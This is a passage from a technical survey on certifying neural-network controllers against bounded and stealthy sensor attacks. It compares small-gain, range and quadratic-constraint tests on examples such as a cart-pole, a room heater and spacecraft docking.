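Over such a long memory, random contributions mostly cancel, while the attacker's all add up. The lean of 31.4 units is more than 28 standard deviations from the mean, and under the same assumptions, the chance of random noise producing it at a given step is below 10⁻¹⁷⁰. More testing with random noise would hardly help, since a run a thousand times as long would raise the largest lean only to about 6.7 units.

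Wang and colleagues take the gap as strong evidence that exhaustive random simulation cannot certify such a loop. Their argument applies to random sampling, not to simulation in general, because they also used simulation to find the damaging lean. The attacks of Weng and colleagues were likewise strong because they used a model of the dynamics.

Random or fixed attacks can still be useful for comparing defences. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), a cart-pole carries several sensors, so the controller can combine their readings and give less weight to one that seems false. The evaluation reports how often the task failed in 50 simulations with attacks of fixed magnitude, such as one on the wheel encoder. Even if none of the 50 runs fails, the true failure rate under the same attacks could be almost 6 per cent (at 95 per cent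 confidence). An attacker who varies the false reading to match the resonance could cause more harm than the attacks in any of the runs.

### Where the certificates and the attack part

For attacks below 1 unit, the curves for the gain test, the range test and the designed attack coincide, so both tests are exact there. This is probably because such attacks cause readings too small to switch any of the ReLU network's neurons on or off, so the network stays linear. A suitable linear part then describes the policy with zero residual, and the peak gain of the remaining linear loop gives the worst lean exactly.

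For larger attacks, the certified and attacked curves separate. The range test certifies a lean of at most 50 units for attacks up to 5.3 units, so this limit also holds at level 5, where the designed attack produces a lean of 31.4 units. The worst possible lean at that level therefore lies between 0.44 and 0.70 degrees, and the certificate overstates it by a factor of at most 1.6. If the lean keeps growing in proportion to the attack, the designed sequence exceeds the 50-unit limit at an attack of about 8 units, or 0.11 degrees, compared with the certified 5.3 units.

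Either the range test or the attack could account for the remaining gap. The range test allows the residual to take its worst value at every step, which may never happen with this network. The attack is planned without the residual, so a sequence that exploits the residual might tilt the pole further.

### What the factor of 5.3 compares

The gain test here relies on a sampled Lipschitz constant, so its 0.014 degrees is not a certificate. A sound bound would certify at most that much. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between the tests can arise only because the network verifier describes the policy much more tightly than a gain does.

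But the range test also benefits from bounding each of the four measurements separately. Rescaling the measurements might have let the gain test certify more, but Wang and colleagues do not report trying it.

The choice of constant may also matter. When a reading passes the point where a neuron switches, the gain of the residual rises gradually from zero, but its Lipschitz constant jumps at once. The gain test agrees with the other two curves up to 1 unit and then fails abruptly, as a jump in the constant would cause it to. If that is the cause, using the residual's true gain would have raised the baseline. The 5.3 combines the effects of all these differences, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

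*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison. It certifies a bound on the energy gain from a disturbance to the plant's state, using a storage function, which plays the role of stored energy in the proof. The baseline describes the nonlinearities by quadratic constraints, as LipSDP does. Checking the condition with α,β-CROWN instead, for the same closed loop and storage function, gives a region 51 times as large. Only the description of the nonlinearities changes, so the whole improvement comes from the verifier.

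That factor measures volume, while 5.3 measures the size of an attack. In four dimensions, a region with 51 times the volume is only about 2.7 times as wide in each direction. The disturbance also has finite energy, so the result does not extend directly to a persistent attack. It does support the view that a verifier can recover much of what coarser descriptions of a network lose. For the controller before training, the region where a gradient-based search found no violations was almost the same as the region the verifier certified, so a better verifier could have added little there.

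### How far the linearised model can be trusted

At a lean of 0.7 degrees, sin θ differs from θ by about one part in 40,000, so the curvature that the linearised model leaves out is probably a minor problem. Friction is a bigger one. In their cart-pole experiment, Wei and colleagues model friction between the cart and the ground as a force of constant size that opposes the cart's motion. The region that the state provably never leaves was larger with their trained controller than with a linear-quadratic regulator, the standard optimal linear controller. Their controller reads the exact state, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a sensor attack.

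The linear model makes it easy to compare friction with an attack. If the policy pushes with k newtons per radian of measured lean, a false angle w has the same effect on the plant as an extra force of k w. A coefficient of friction of only 0.01 gives a force of

0.01 × 1.1 × 9.8 ≈ 0.11 newtons

on the cart and pole. With k = 50, a proof that allows for any force of this size has to treat it like a false reading of 0.12 degrees, which already exceeds the 0.074 degrees that the range test certifies. Friction would use up the whole certified attack unless k were above about 83. On real hardware, a designer would therefore have to include friction in the model, or accept a larger lean.

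### Learned models and rounded actions

The second experiment did not assume that the designer knows the plant. Wang and colleagues fitted a model to 100 episodes, which total only one minute of recorded motion, and the range test certified almost the same region with it as with the true linearised model. The bootstrap doesn't prove its error bound, so the result indicates how much data the method needs but doesn't certify the nonlinear simulator.

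The range test also certified a region for the policy with its output rounded to discrete levels, as many reinforcement learning tasks require. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 newtons changes the force by up to 0.05 newtons, which for k = 50 is equivalent to a false reading of up to 0.057 degrees, or about 4 units. Wider spacing between levels causes larger errors, so coarse rounding can use up most of the sensor error that the certificate would otherwise tolerate from an attacker.

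## Tests that keep more of the link between plant and network

The two tests in the cart-pole experiment use only the size of the policy's action, apart from any linear part that the designer moves into the plant, so they have to allow for an action that reinforces every disturbance. A single gain also doesn't show which measurement drives which action, or whether the policy reacts more strongly to one measurement than to another. Quadratic constraints keep some of this information, and the resulting test is still one semidefinite program.

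### Inequalities for every input and output

A quadratic constraint on a block is a quadratic inequality that holds for every input and output the block can produce. Suppose the thermostat in the room example is wired correctly, so that its action always lies between 0 and −5y. Then u and u + 5y never have the same sign, and

−u(u + 5y) ≥ 0.

Control engineers call the region between two such lines a sector. This one contains every linear policy u = −Ky with K between 0 and 5, and many nonlinear ones.

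Leave out the model error for the moment, and write x₊ = 0.5x + 0.2u for the next state. Without an attack y = x, and multiplying out gives

x₊² = 0.25x² + 0.04 u(u + 5x).

The last term is never positive, so the deviation from the target at least halves at every step. The gain test fails when applied to the whole policy because γπ g_yu can reach 5 × 0.4 = 2.

With an attack, y = x + w, and the following identity holds:

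2x₊² − x² − 4w² − (8/75) u(u + 5y) = −½(x + 2u/15)² − 4(w + u/15)².

The right side is never positive. The last term on the left is never negative, because of the constraint. Dropping it leaves

2x₊² ≤ x² + 4w².

If the system starts from rest, summing this inequality over all steps shows that the sum of x² is at most 4 times the sum of w², so the energy gain from the attack to the state is at most 2. This bound is exact, because the policy u = −5y reaches it when the attack changes sign at every step.

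In general, a computer looks for a function V(x) = xᵀPx, which plays the role of stored energy, and a multiplier λi ≥ 0 for each constraint, such that

V(x₊) − V(x) + ‖x‖² − c²‖w‖² + Σ λi (constraint i) ≤ 0

for all states, attacks and block outputs. As in LipSDP, finding the smallest c is a semidefinite program. In the example, V = 2x², c = 2 and the multiplier is 8/75.

The model error adds the constraint γΔ²α² − δ² ≥ 0. With γΔ = 0.1 and no attack, the program proves that the room returns to its target for any policy in a sector inside −7y to 2y. The gain test requires a sector inside −2y to 2y. No test could allow a wider sector than the program does, because −7y and 2y were already the exact limits for linear policies.

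With a single measurement, a designer can get the same result by moving −2.5y into the plant and applying the gain test to the residual. With quadratic constraints, the designer doesn't have to choose this linear part and can use a separate sector for each measurement or each neuron.

Some blocks, such as delays, have memory and satisfy an inequality only when it is summed from the start up to any later time. Control engineers call this summed inequality an integral quadratic constraint. It enters the program in the same way as an inequality that holds at each step, because the proof already adds up all the steps.

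### The small-gain test as a special case

A policy gain is also a quadratic constraint, namely γπ²y² − u² ≥ 0. It describes the symmetric sector from −γπ y to γπ y. If the program contains only this constraint, it reproduces the small-gain test in the energy norm. For the room without model error, take γπ = 2.5, V = 12.5x² and a multiplier of 1:

12.5x₊² − 12.5x² + 6.25x² − u² = −½(u − 2.5x)².

For any gain below 2.5, V falls at every step until the room reaches its target. The small-gain condition gives the same limit, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.

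The sector constraint for the correctly wired thermostat contains the term −5uy, which encodes that the action opposes the measurement. The gain constraint contains no product of u and y, so the sign of the feedback does not affect it.

### Bounds on the partial derivatives of a policy

Early work applied quadratic constraints to small networks in reinforcement learning, but the method needed the exact weights and had to compute a new region of safe weights at each training step. In *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, Jin and Lavaei (2018) certified the whole set of policies whose partial derivatives stay within given bounds, so training can change the weights freely as long as the bounds hold.

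They split each action into one part per measurement by setting the measurements to zero one at a time. For a policy with two measurements and π(0, 0) = 0,

π(y1, y2) = [π(y1, y2) − π(0, y2)] + [π(0, y2) − π(0, 0)].

Only y1 changes in the first bracket. If the derivative with respect to y1 lies between a1 and b1, this part, q1, lies between a1 y1 and b1 y1, so

(q1 − a1 y1)(b1 y1 − q1) ≥ 0.

The second part satisfies the same kind of inequality with its own bounds, and each inequality gets its own multiplier. If an action does not depend on a measurement, both bounds are zero and that part disappears.

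Jin and Lavaei illustrate the benefit with a function whose two outputs are tanh(0.5y1) − a y1 and sin y2, where a is unknown but at most 0.1 in magnitude. A Lipschitz constant for this function must be at least 1, and it allows either output to depend on either input. The separate bounds restrict the first output to depend only on y1, with a slope between −0.1 and 0.6.

The Lipschitz constraint is not in general a special case of the new one, although the paper presents it that way. For example, bounds of ±1 on two partial derivatives allow u = y1 + y2, whose Euclidean Lipschitz constant is √2, which is greater than 1. A designer who knows both kinds of bound can include both in the program.

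Their stability condition is a semidefinite program of the form above, in continuous time. It requires a plant that is stable without the policy, and it bounds the energy gain from an exploration signal to the state. The exploration signal is the random variation that a learning algorithm adds to its actions. The result also covers sensor attacks, because a false reading changes the action by

e = π(x + w) − π(x), with ‖e‖ ≤ L‖w‖,

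where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant. If the gain from the exploration signal to the state is c, the gain from the attack to the state is therefore at most cL.

The method was tested on two tasks with several controllers, each of which receives only part of the state. In the first, four aircraft keep a formation using the distances to their neighbours. In the second, generators in a 39-bus model of the New England power grid restore the grid's frequency after a disturbance. The table shows the largest Lipschitz constant for which the program proved stability.

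| Information used | Aircraft | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| A single gain | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Also which measurements each controller receives | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Also the sign of most derivatives | 2.5 | 1.1 |

The second row uses only facts that the designer fixes in advance. The third row is less reliable because Jin and Lavaei took the signs from derivatives observed during training. A derivative that was positive in every sample may still be negative at some measurement that an attacker can produce. Bound propagation on the Jacobian could prove the signs for a whole region.

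Another weakness is that the constraints on the nonlinear terms hold only while each aircraft's angle stays within 90 degrees and the angle differences in the grid stay within 60 degrees. A bound on the energy gain does not by itself keep the angles within those ranges.

For linear plants, Jin and Lavaei also prove a partial converse. If the program has no solution, the loop is unstable for some set of parts that satisfy the same bounds in the energy norm. As in Khammash and Pearson's proof, these parts have memory, which a static policy lacks.

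### From one constraint per neuron to one per network

Derivative bounds treat the network as a single block. Wang, Seiler and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, where every neuron has its own constraint, and propose a program that falls between the two. They look for a bound c on the loop's incremental energy gain, which again compares two runs of the loop. If both runs start from the same state, the energy of the difference between their outputs is at most c times the energy of the difference between their disturbances, over every horizon.

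Their full program combines LipSDP's slope inequality for each neuron with the plant equations and the constraints on the model error. The matrix has a row for every neuron, so it grows with the network's depth. A network with 20 layers of 50 neurons adds 1,000 rows.

Their incremental small-gain program replaces all the neuron constraints with a single one, ‖Δu‖² ≤ L²‖Δξ‖², where Δ denotes the difference between the two runs. The vector ξ contains every signal that might reach the network: the plant's state, the output of the uncertainty block and the disturbance. The program's size does not depend on the network's depth, but how strongly the network responds to each part of ξ, and with which sign, cannot be read from L.

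The program between these two extremes summarises the network with a more general quadratic expression,

S = ΔξᵀY1Δξ + 2ΔξᵀY3Δu + ΔuᵀY2Δu,

and checks two conditions:

- For the network, S ≤ 0 for all differences that the neuron constraints allow.
- For the plant, V(Δx₊) − V(Δx) + ‖Δe‖² − c²‖Δd‖² plus the weighted constraints on the model error is at most S, where d is the disturbance and e the output of interest.

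Together they show that the left side of the second condition is never positive, which gives the energy gain c. Setting Y1 = −I, Y3 = 0 and Y2 = I/L² gives the small-gain program. For the correctly wired thermostat, S = u² + 5yu, so the sign of the feedback appears in Y3.

If Y1, Y2 and Y3 can take any values, the two conditions are equivalent to the full program, but the first is then as large as the network. Wang, Seiler and colleagues shrink it in three steps:

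1. Choose Y1 and run a Lipschitz tool, such as ECLipsE or EP-LipSDP, to get multipliers for every layer except the last.
2. Keep these fixed and optimise the last layer's multipliers, Y2, Y3 and V. The size of this program depends only on the plant and the last two layers.
3. If no certificate results, keep the network's multipliers, Y2 and Y3 fixed, optimise Y1 and V, and return to step 1 with the new Y1.

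They allow ten rounds for each trial value of c. If none succeeds, the answer is "unknown", because the full program might still have a solution.

The table gives each program's best bound on the incremental energy gain. The first five rows are synthetic examples with 50 neurons per layer.

| Loop | Full program | Reduced program | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, 20 layers | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
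| One state, 100 layers | out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One state, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five states, 20 layers | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five states, 5,000 layers | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

Each depth uses a different network, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the three rows where the full program finished, the reduced program closed 87 to 97 per cent of the gap between the small-gain bound and the full bound. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, the full program failed at 80 layers and above.

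The choice of Lipschitz tool can matter more than the choice of program. For the one-state plant and 100 layers, the reduced program gave 6.49 with EP-LipSDP but 10.32 with a fast variant of ECLipsE, which is worse than the 7.35 that small gain gave with EP-LipSDP. At 5,000 layers, only the fast variants remain practical.

Most controllers are far smaller than this. The docking network has 514 neurons, and the full program ran for it on the same laptop. A policy the size of the cart-pole network needs no reduction, so its designer can use the full program and get the tightest of the three bounds.

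### How a sensor attack would enter the docking model

In the docking example, a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches another in orbit. A linear controller K computes the thrust from the relative positions and velocities, and a network adds a correction. The thrusters may deliver up to 5 per cent more or less than commanded. The disturbance is an extra thrust, and the output is the whole state, so the bound of 1.15 limits how far unwanted thrust moves the spacecraft. Both parts of the controller receive the exact state.

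The general model of Wang, Seiler and colleagues also allows the disturbance to enter the network's input. For a sensor attack w, the network would read x + w. The linear controller would read the same false values, so the attack would add Kw to the commanded thrust. This would affect both the spacecraft's motion and the input of the uncertainty block. The program keeps its form, but the designer must solve it again with these new paths, since the attack may have a very different gain from the thrust disturbance.

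We can get a rough bound without solving a new program. A false reading changes the commanded thrust by at most (‖K‖ + L)‖w‖, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and the thrusters can enlarge this change by 5 per cent. Treating the result as a thrust disturbance gives a gain from the attack to the state of at most 1.15 × 1.05 × (‖K‖ + L). This bound is usually loose because it adds the sizes of the controller's and the network's responses even where the responses cancel.

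### From an energy gain to a peak

An energy gain c limits only the average size of the response to a persistent disturbance, as in the energy-norm version of the three conditions. If the disturbance never exceeds d∞ in Euclidean norm, the root-mean-square deviation over any horizon is at most c d∞.

In the docking example, if the unwanted thrust is at most 0.1 newtons, the root-mean-square difference between the disturbed and undisturbed runs is at most 0.115, with positions in metres and velocities in metres per second. The model takes one step per second, so an hour has 3,600 steps, and the gain alone does not rule out a deviation of 0.115 × √3,600 = 6.9 at one of them. This matters because a collision depends on the deviation at a single step, which can be large even when the average is small.

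A nonlinear loop has no general rule like the factor of 2n + 1 that limits the peak gain of a linear one, but the certificate often contains enough information to bound the peak. Suppose that every constraint holds at each step and not just in the sum, and that the output is the whole state. The program has then proved that

V(x₊) ≤ V(x) − ‖x‖² + c²‖w‖².

Let p_max and p_min be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. Since ‖x‖² is at least V(x)/p_max, it follows that

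V(x₊) ≤ (1 − 1/p_max) V(x) + c²‖w‖².

Let w∞ now also bound the attack's Euclidean size. Starting from rest, V never exceeds p_max c² w∞², so at every step

‖x‖ ≤ c w∞ √(p_max/p_min).

For the room, V = 2x² and the two eigenvalues are equal. The state therefore never exceeds 2w∞, which is also the exact worst case for the policy u = −5y. The docking model meets both assumptions, so the same argument bounds the peak difference between a disturbed and an undisturbed run. The designer needs both the matrix P and the gain to use this argument.

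If p_max is much larger than p_min, this bound is loose. The designer can then search directly for a P that gives a small peak by replacing ‖x‖² in the program with εV(x) and trying several values of ε.

A peak bound also lets the designer use constraints that hold only in a limited region, as the policy gains in condition (3) do. The designer checks that the set of states with V(x) ≤ p_max c² w∞² lies inside that region and that the false readings stay there too.

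The quadratic test gives a tighter bound than the range test for small attacks, but a looser one for large attacks. For example, the correctly wired version of the limited heater applies −3y until its action reaches 1.5. Without model error, the range test bounds the state by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 for every attack. The action also lies between 0 and −5y, so the quadratic test bounds the state by 2w∞. For an attack of 0.1, this bound is 0.2, a third of the range test's.

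### Certified regions of attraction

Another group of methods looks for the region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the plant returns to its target. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* describes a way to train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together, so that the certified part of this region becomes large. Within a chosen box, the verifier α,β-CROWN checks that each state satisfies one of two conditions:

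- V(x) is at least some level ρ.
- V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction in the next step, and the next state stays in the box.

If a trajectory starts at a state with V(x) < ρ, V then stays below ρ and the trajectory converges to the target. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box, including parts outside the certified region, which made the problem unnecessarily hard. During training, a gradient search that takes little compute finds states that violate the conditions. The verifier proves afterwards that the conditions hold.

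The method also covers output feedback, where the controller does not receive the full state. A second network helps estimate the state from the measurements, and the verifier treats the true state and the estimation error as one larger state. The largest certified system had eight dimensions. One example is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and senses its surroundings with a limited-range lidar.

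This certificate assumes that only the initial state is uncertain and that every measurement is exact. A designer could give the verifier a bounded false reading w as another input and use it to prove that, whenever V(x) < ρ, the next state also satisfies this bound and lies in the box for every permitted w. With output feedback, the false reading also corrupts the estimator, which carries the error into later steps. The proof would show that the plant stays in the region under attack, but not that it reaches the target.

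Other certificates of this kind describe the network exactly. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, use the fact that p = relu(y) holds exactly when

p ≥ 0, p − y ≥ 0 and p(p − y) = 0.

The slope constraints in LipSDP allow a neuron to be partly on, but these conditions do not. The difference is visible in the network u = relu(y) − relu(−y), for which LipSDP gives a bound of 2 instead of 1. With p = relu(y) and q = relu(−y),

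(p − q − y)² = p(p − y) + q(q + y) − pq − (p − y)(q + y).

The first two terms on the right are zero, and the last two are never positive. The square is therefore zero and u = y, so the gain is 1. Semidefinite programs can search for such identities by writing polynomials as sums of squares. The search takes a lot of computation for large networks, and deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even with a single neuron.

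Detailleur and colleagues also show how a local proof can go wrong. In their example the state doubles at every step, x₊ = 2x, so the loop is plainly unstable. But the function

V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5

is never negative and decreases at every step from any nonzero state with |x| ≤ 0.5. It decreases because it has a peak at zero, and the state is moving away from that peak. A valid local certificate therefore also needs a level set of V that contains the target and lies inside the region under study. The framework applies to policies that read the exact state, so it does not bound the effect of an attack either.

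### Training within certified limits

A designer can also enforce a certificate during training. Jin and Lavaei did this by scaling down the weights of every layer whenever the network's Lipschitz constant exceeded the certified value. The learned controllers reduced the cost from a conventional controller's 50.8 to 23.9 on the power grid, and from 58.3 to 41.0 in the formation task. Without a limit on the Lipschitz constant, the policy for the power grid performed slightly better at first, but its performance began to deteriorate after about 500 iterations. It eventually lost all its gains and began to destabilise the grid.

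Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, enforce a disk margin, which measures how much the strength and timing of the control action can change together before the loop may become unstable. They describe the change with an uncertainty block of limited energy gain, and each neuron with a sector constraint. After every learning step, a semidefinite program checks whether the new controller meets the margin. If it doesn't, further programs move the controller's parameters to nearby values that do.

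The method's test case was a cart that carries a flexible rod. The required margin allowed the action's strength to vary between 70 and 143 per cent of its intended value, or its phase to shift by 20 degrees. Out of a maximum reward of 4,000, networks without a guarantee reached about 3,000. The network with the guaranteed margin reached about 2,250, a quarter less, and a linear controller with the same guarantee reached about 1,500.

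Junnarkar and colleagues computed the margin for a model with a rigid rod but trained the controller on a model with a flexible one. The guarantee applies to the flexible model only if the error caused by the rod's bending stays within the margin, and they did not check whether it does.

A disk margin guarantees stability under some false readings. Multiplying the only measurement of a linear plant by a constant has the same effect on the loop as multiplying the plant's input by that constant. The controller in the experiment therefore stabilises the rigid model even if an attacker scales the position reading by a constant factor between 0.70 and 1.43. The margin does not show how far the cart moves if the attacker adds an error to the reading.

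## Attacks the certificate does not cover

The certificate covers every attack that adds at most w∞ to each reading. Wang and colleagues assume this limit, and neither the three conditions nor the range test justifies it. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022) object in *Resiliency of Perception-Based Controllers Against Attacks* that an attacker who controls a sensor would not stick to small errors. The designer therefore needs a separate argument for w∞.

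### Where a bound on the attack can come from

The sensor's physical range limits the error in its reading, but usually only very loosely. An angle sensor that covers a full turn can be wrong by 180 degrees, about 2,400 times the 0.074 degrees that the range test certified on the cart-pole. The controller can clip the reading at the lean limit of 0.70 degrees in either direction. The error is then at most 1.4 degrees as long as the pole stays within that limit, but this is still 19 times the certified error.

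Redundant sensors give much better protection. Suppose three encoders measure the angle and the controller uses the middle reading. If the attacker falsifies only one encoder, the middle reading lies between the two unaltered readings or equals one of them, so its error is no greater than the larger of their errors. With 4,096 steps per turn, that error is at most 0.044 degrees, which is within the certified limit.

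This argument fails if the attacker reaches two of the three sensors, and some attacks reach several sensors at once. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* lists fake GPS signals, sound aimed at gyroscopes and electromagnetic interference with magnetometers. Three identical gyroscopes on one circuit board are all exposed to the same sound, so redundancy works better with different kinds of sensors.

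A filter that rejects sudden jumps does not limit the total error, because an attacker can increase the false reading slowly. If the filter accepts changes of up to 0.01 degrees per step, the error can pass 0.074 degrees after eight steps, or 0.16 seconds.

### When the attack exceeds the bound

The proof gives no bound above w∞, but the loop does not necessarily fail there. With the limited heater, for example, the room stays within 0.75 degrees of its target however large the false readings are, because the plant is stable and the heater is weak.

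An unstable plant with a limited motor can fail permanently. One example is the plant x[t+1] = 1.1 x[t] + 0.2 u[t] with the policy u = −3y + 0.6 y|y|, where the action stays at 3.6 in magnitude once |y| exceeds 2. The best certificate found earlier for this policy covers attacks up to 0.60. The state stays bounded for every attack below 5.2, so the loop is also safe under attacks between 0.60 and 5.2, which the certificate does not cover.

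A constant false reading of −6 takes the state past 7.2 in ten steps. From there this motor can no longer bring it back, even if every later reading is correct.

### Falsified sensor scales

Some attacks depend on the true signal. If an attacker changes a sensor's calibration so that it reports (1 + s)x instead of x, the added error is w = s x. Its size depends on the state, which is what the certificate is meant to bound, so the designer cannot fix w∞ in advance.

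The scale error belongs in an uncertainty block with input α = x, output δ = s x and gain |s|. In the plant equations, the block's output enters only the next state, so the designer has to add a path from δ to the measurement. The induction over time still works because δ[t] depends only on x[t], which earlier signals determine.

For the room without model error, the new block has g_yδ = 1, g_αδ = 0 and g_αu = 0.4. Hence β1 = 0, and condition (2) becomes

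β2 = γπ (0.4 + 0.4|s|) = 0.4 γπ (1 + |s|) < 1.

A policy with gain 1.2 passes for scale errors up to about 108 per cent. This limit is exact for the miswired thermostat u = +1.2y. The correctly wired thermostat, u = −1.2y, tolerates readings up to 6.25 times the true value, an error of 525 per cent. If the plant model also has an error of gain 0.1, the certified limit falls from about 108 per cent to 67 per cent.

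A scale error alone never moves a room that is exactly on target. But it raises the loop gain, which leaves less room for an added signal. If the policy gain of 1.2 holds for measurements up to 1, condition (3) allows an added attack of 1 − 0.48(1 + |s|):

| Scale error | β2 | Certified added attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.04 |

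Blocked sensors and replayed readings can be described by the same scheme. A blocked sensor that reports zero has a scale factor of 0. A reading replayed from earlier in the same run cannot exceed the largest true value so far, so the replay has a peak gain of at most 1. Neither attack can raise β2 above 0.48 in the room.

In an unstable plant, both attacks can remove the feedback that keeps the state bounded, and readings that are too small are also dangerous. With K0 = −3 in the unstable plant above, the scale error enters the state equation as −0.6δ, and g_αδ is 0.6/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2. Condition (1) then requires |s| < 0.83. This limit is exact for readings that are too small, because the linear controller can no longer stabilize the plant if the sensor reports less than a sixth of the true value.

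### Attacks limited by a detector

Many control systems compare each reading with a prediction and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, review attacks that stay below the alarm threshold, which they call stealthy. The typical detector in their review runs a copy of the plant model,

x̂[t+1] = A x̂[t] + B u[t] + K r[t], with r[t] = y[t] − C x̂[t].

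The residual r is the part of the reading that the model did not predict. Some detectors check each residual separately, while others sum residuals over a window or accumulate small deviations over time. A lower alarm threshold leaves the attacker less freedom but causes more false alarms. Anand and colleagues usually assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the plant, the controller, the detector and the threshold.

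For a stable plant, such a detector can justify w∞. Take the room without model error or noise and set K = 0.5. The estimation error e = x − x̂ follows

e[t+1] = 0.5 e[t] − 0.5 r[t].

If the residual never exceeds τ, then |e| ≤ τ. The false part of the reading is w = r − e, so its magnitude is at most 2τ until the alarm goes off. This holds for any policy, because the detector receives the action as an input. With a policy gain of 0.8, the certificate for this room covers attacks up to 0.68, so an alarm threshold of 0.34 is low enough.

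The same argument fails for an unstable plant if the attacker can falsify every reading. For the plant that grows by 10 per cent per step, the estimation error follows e[t+1] = 1.1 e[t] − K r[t]. The error can grow from 0.001 to more than 1 in 73 steps while the residual stays at zero. More generally, Khazraei and colleagues prove that stealthy attacks can drive the state of an unstable linear plant with a linear controller arbitrarily far. For the pole on the cart, the bound must therefore come from at least one reading that the attacker cannot falsify, or from a physical limit.

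Anand and colleagues note that an attacker with full knowledge of the system and control of both its sensors and actuators can carry out a covert attack, which is provably undetectable.

### The output-to-output gain

The energy gain from the attack to the state measures damage relative to the size of the attack. Against a stealthy attacker, measuring damage relative to the residual, the signal the detector receives, is more useful. The output-to-output gain, a measure from 2015, is the largest energy ‖y_p‖² of a performance signal y_p that an attack can cause while the residual's energy ‖r‖² is at most 1.

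For the room, let y_p be the deviation x and let the policy be u = −2.5y. The estimate x̂ then stays at zero and

x[t+1] = 0.5 x[t] − 0.5 r[t].

The energy gain from r to x is 1, so the output-to-output gain is also 1. The output-to-output gain differs from the ordinary gain because it compares the attack's effect with the residual instead of with the attack itself. For example, a constant false reading of 1 moves the room by 0.5 degrees and leaves a residual of 0.5, so the effect is half the size of the attack but equal to the residual.

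Seifullaev and Teixeira (2025) extended the measure to nonlinear loops in *Impact analysis of hidden faults in nonlinear control systems using output-to-output gain*. Their attacker can add a signal to some readings and change others in the sensor's firmware, so that the controller receives φ(y) instead of y. The function φ would be redundant if the attacker could add any signal to every reading, but they argue that continuous injection into every channel may be impractical, whereas a firmware change keeps working without further input.

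The function φ must satisfy a quadratic constraint, such as a sector. Seifullaev and Teixeira look for a function V(x) ≥ 0 with

dV/dt ≤ ‖r‖² − γ‖y_p‖²

for every φ that satisfies the constraint. Integrating this inequality shows that the output-to-output gain is at most 1/γ. The search is a semidefinite program like the one for the energy gain, with the residual in place of the attack.

Their example has three states and two sensors. The attacker adds a signal to the second reading and can replace the first, x1, with x1 − 0.5 sin x1. The results are ratios of energies:

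| Case | Output-to-output gain |
|---|---|
| Added signal only, computed gain | 2.007 |
| Added signal only, best 15-second attack found | 1.79 |
| Same signal plus the altered first reading | 5.4 |
| Upper bound for every φ in the same sector | 19.1 |

The altered reading triples the energy of the damage, which raises its root-mean-square size by a factor of about 1.7. Seifullaev and Teixeira did not optimise the added signal for the altered sensor, so the worst case could be well above 5.4.

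The plant in this example is unstable, but the gain without the altered reading is still finite. Only x1 grows by itself, and in that case its sensor is not attacked, so any growing error in the estimate of x1 appears in the residual.

The 19.1 figure applies only to functions φ inside the chosen sector. Seifullaev and Teixeira justify this restriction by assuming that the attacker wants to degrade the system without making it unstable, which is not true of an attacker who wants to cause a crash. They leave multiplicative attacks to later work, although a scale factor that varies within known limits already satisfies their sector constraint. Their controller is linear, so to include a neural policy, a designer would have to add constraints for its neurons to the optimization program.

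The measure is also based on energy, so it suits attacks whose residual eventually decays. The peak-norm calculation for the room is better suited to a persistent attack and a detector that checks each residual separately.

### More stable loops can hide attacks better

Khazraei and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if, for every possible detector, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a missed attack is at least 1 − ε. Random guessing gives a sum of 1, so no detector can do much better than guessing when ε is small.

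A more stable closed loop can make some sensor attacks harder to detect if the plant is nonlinear. Under these attacks, the readings resemble those of a loop recovering from a small disturbance. A more stable loop recovers faster, so the readings look unusual for a shorter time. How far the attack can push the true state depends on how unstable the plant is without the controller. For linear plants, the controller design does not affect whether an effective stealthy attack exists.

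Khazraei and colleagues prove only sufficient conditions for vulnerability, so a highly stable loop is not necessarily vulnerable. In their simulation, attacks drove an inverted pendulum into the unsafe region while the residual stayed at its normal level. A designer who lowers β2 to pass the small-gain test by a wide margin should therefore not expect attacks to become easier to detect.

### Camera images

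A policy that reads a camera image has thousands of inputs, and tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large error. Suppose a network estimates the pole's angle from 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and each pixel changes the estimate by up to 0.001 radian per unit of brightness. Changing every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image, can then shift the estimate by 0.039 radian, or 2.2 degrees. This shift is 30 times the attack that the range test certified on the cart-pole.

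A bound on the pixels gives no useful w∞ by itself. The designer has to set w∞ on the estimated state, where it must cover both the attack and the network's ordinary error. A verifier can bound the effect of small pixel changes on one image. But to cover a whole run, the designer also needs to know which images the camera can produce in each state, and Khazraei and colleagues treat that relation as unknown.

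Some analyses assume that the ordinary perception error stays below a fixed bound while the state is in a safe set around the operating point. This assumption adds another regional condition to a certificate, because the proof must show that the state never leaves the set.

### The least noise that causes a failure

Instead of proving safety for every run, Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, start from one given state and look for the smallest sensor error that can lead to a failure. Their method works for policies that choose from a short list of actions, such as pushing the cart left or right:

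1. Build a tree in which each branch is a possible action.
2. For each action, use a neural network verifier and a binary search to find the smallest false reading that makes the policy choose it.
3. Always extend the path whose largest required error so far is smallest.
4. Stop when a path reaches an unsafe state.

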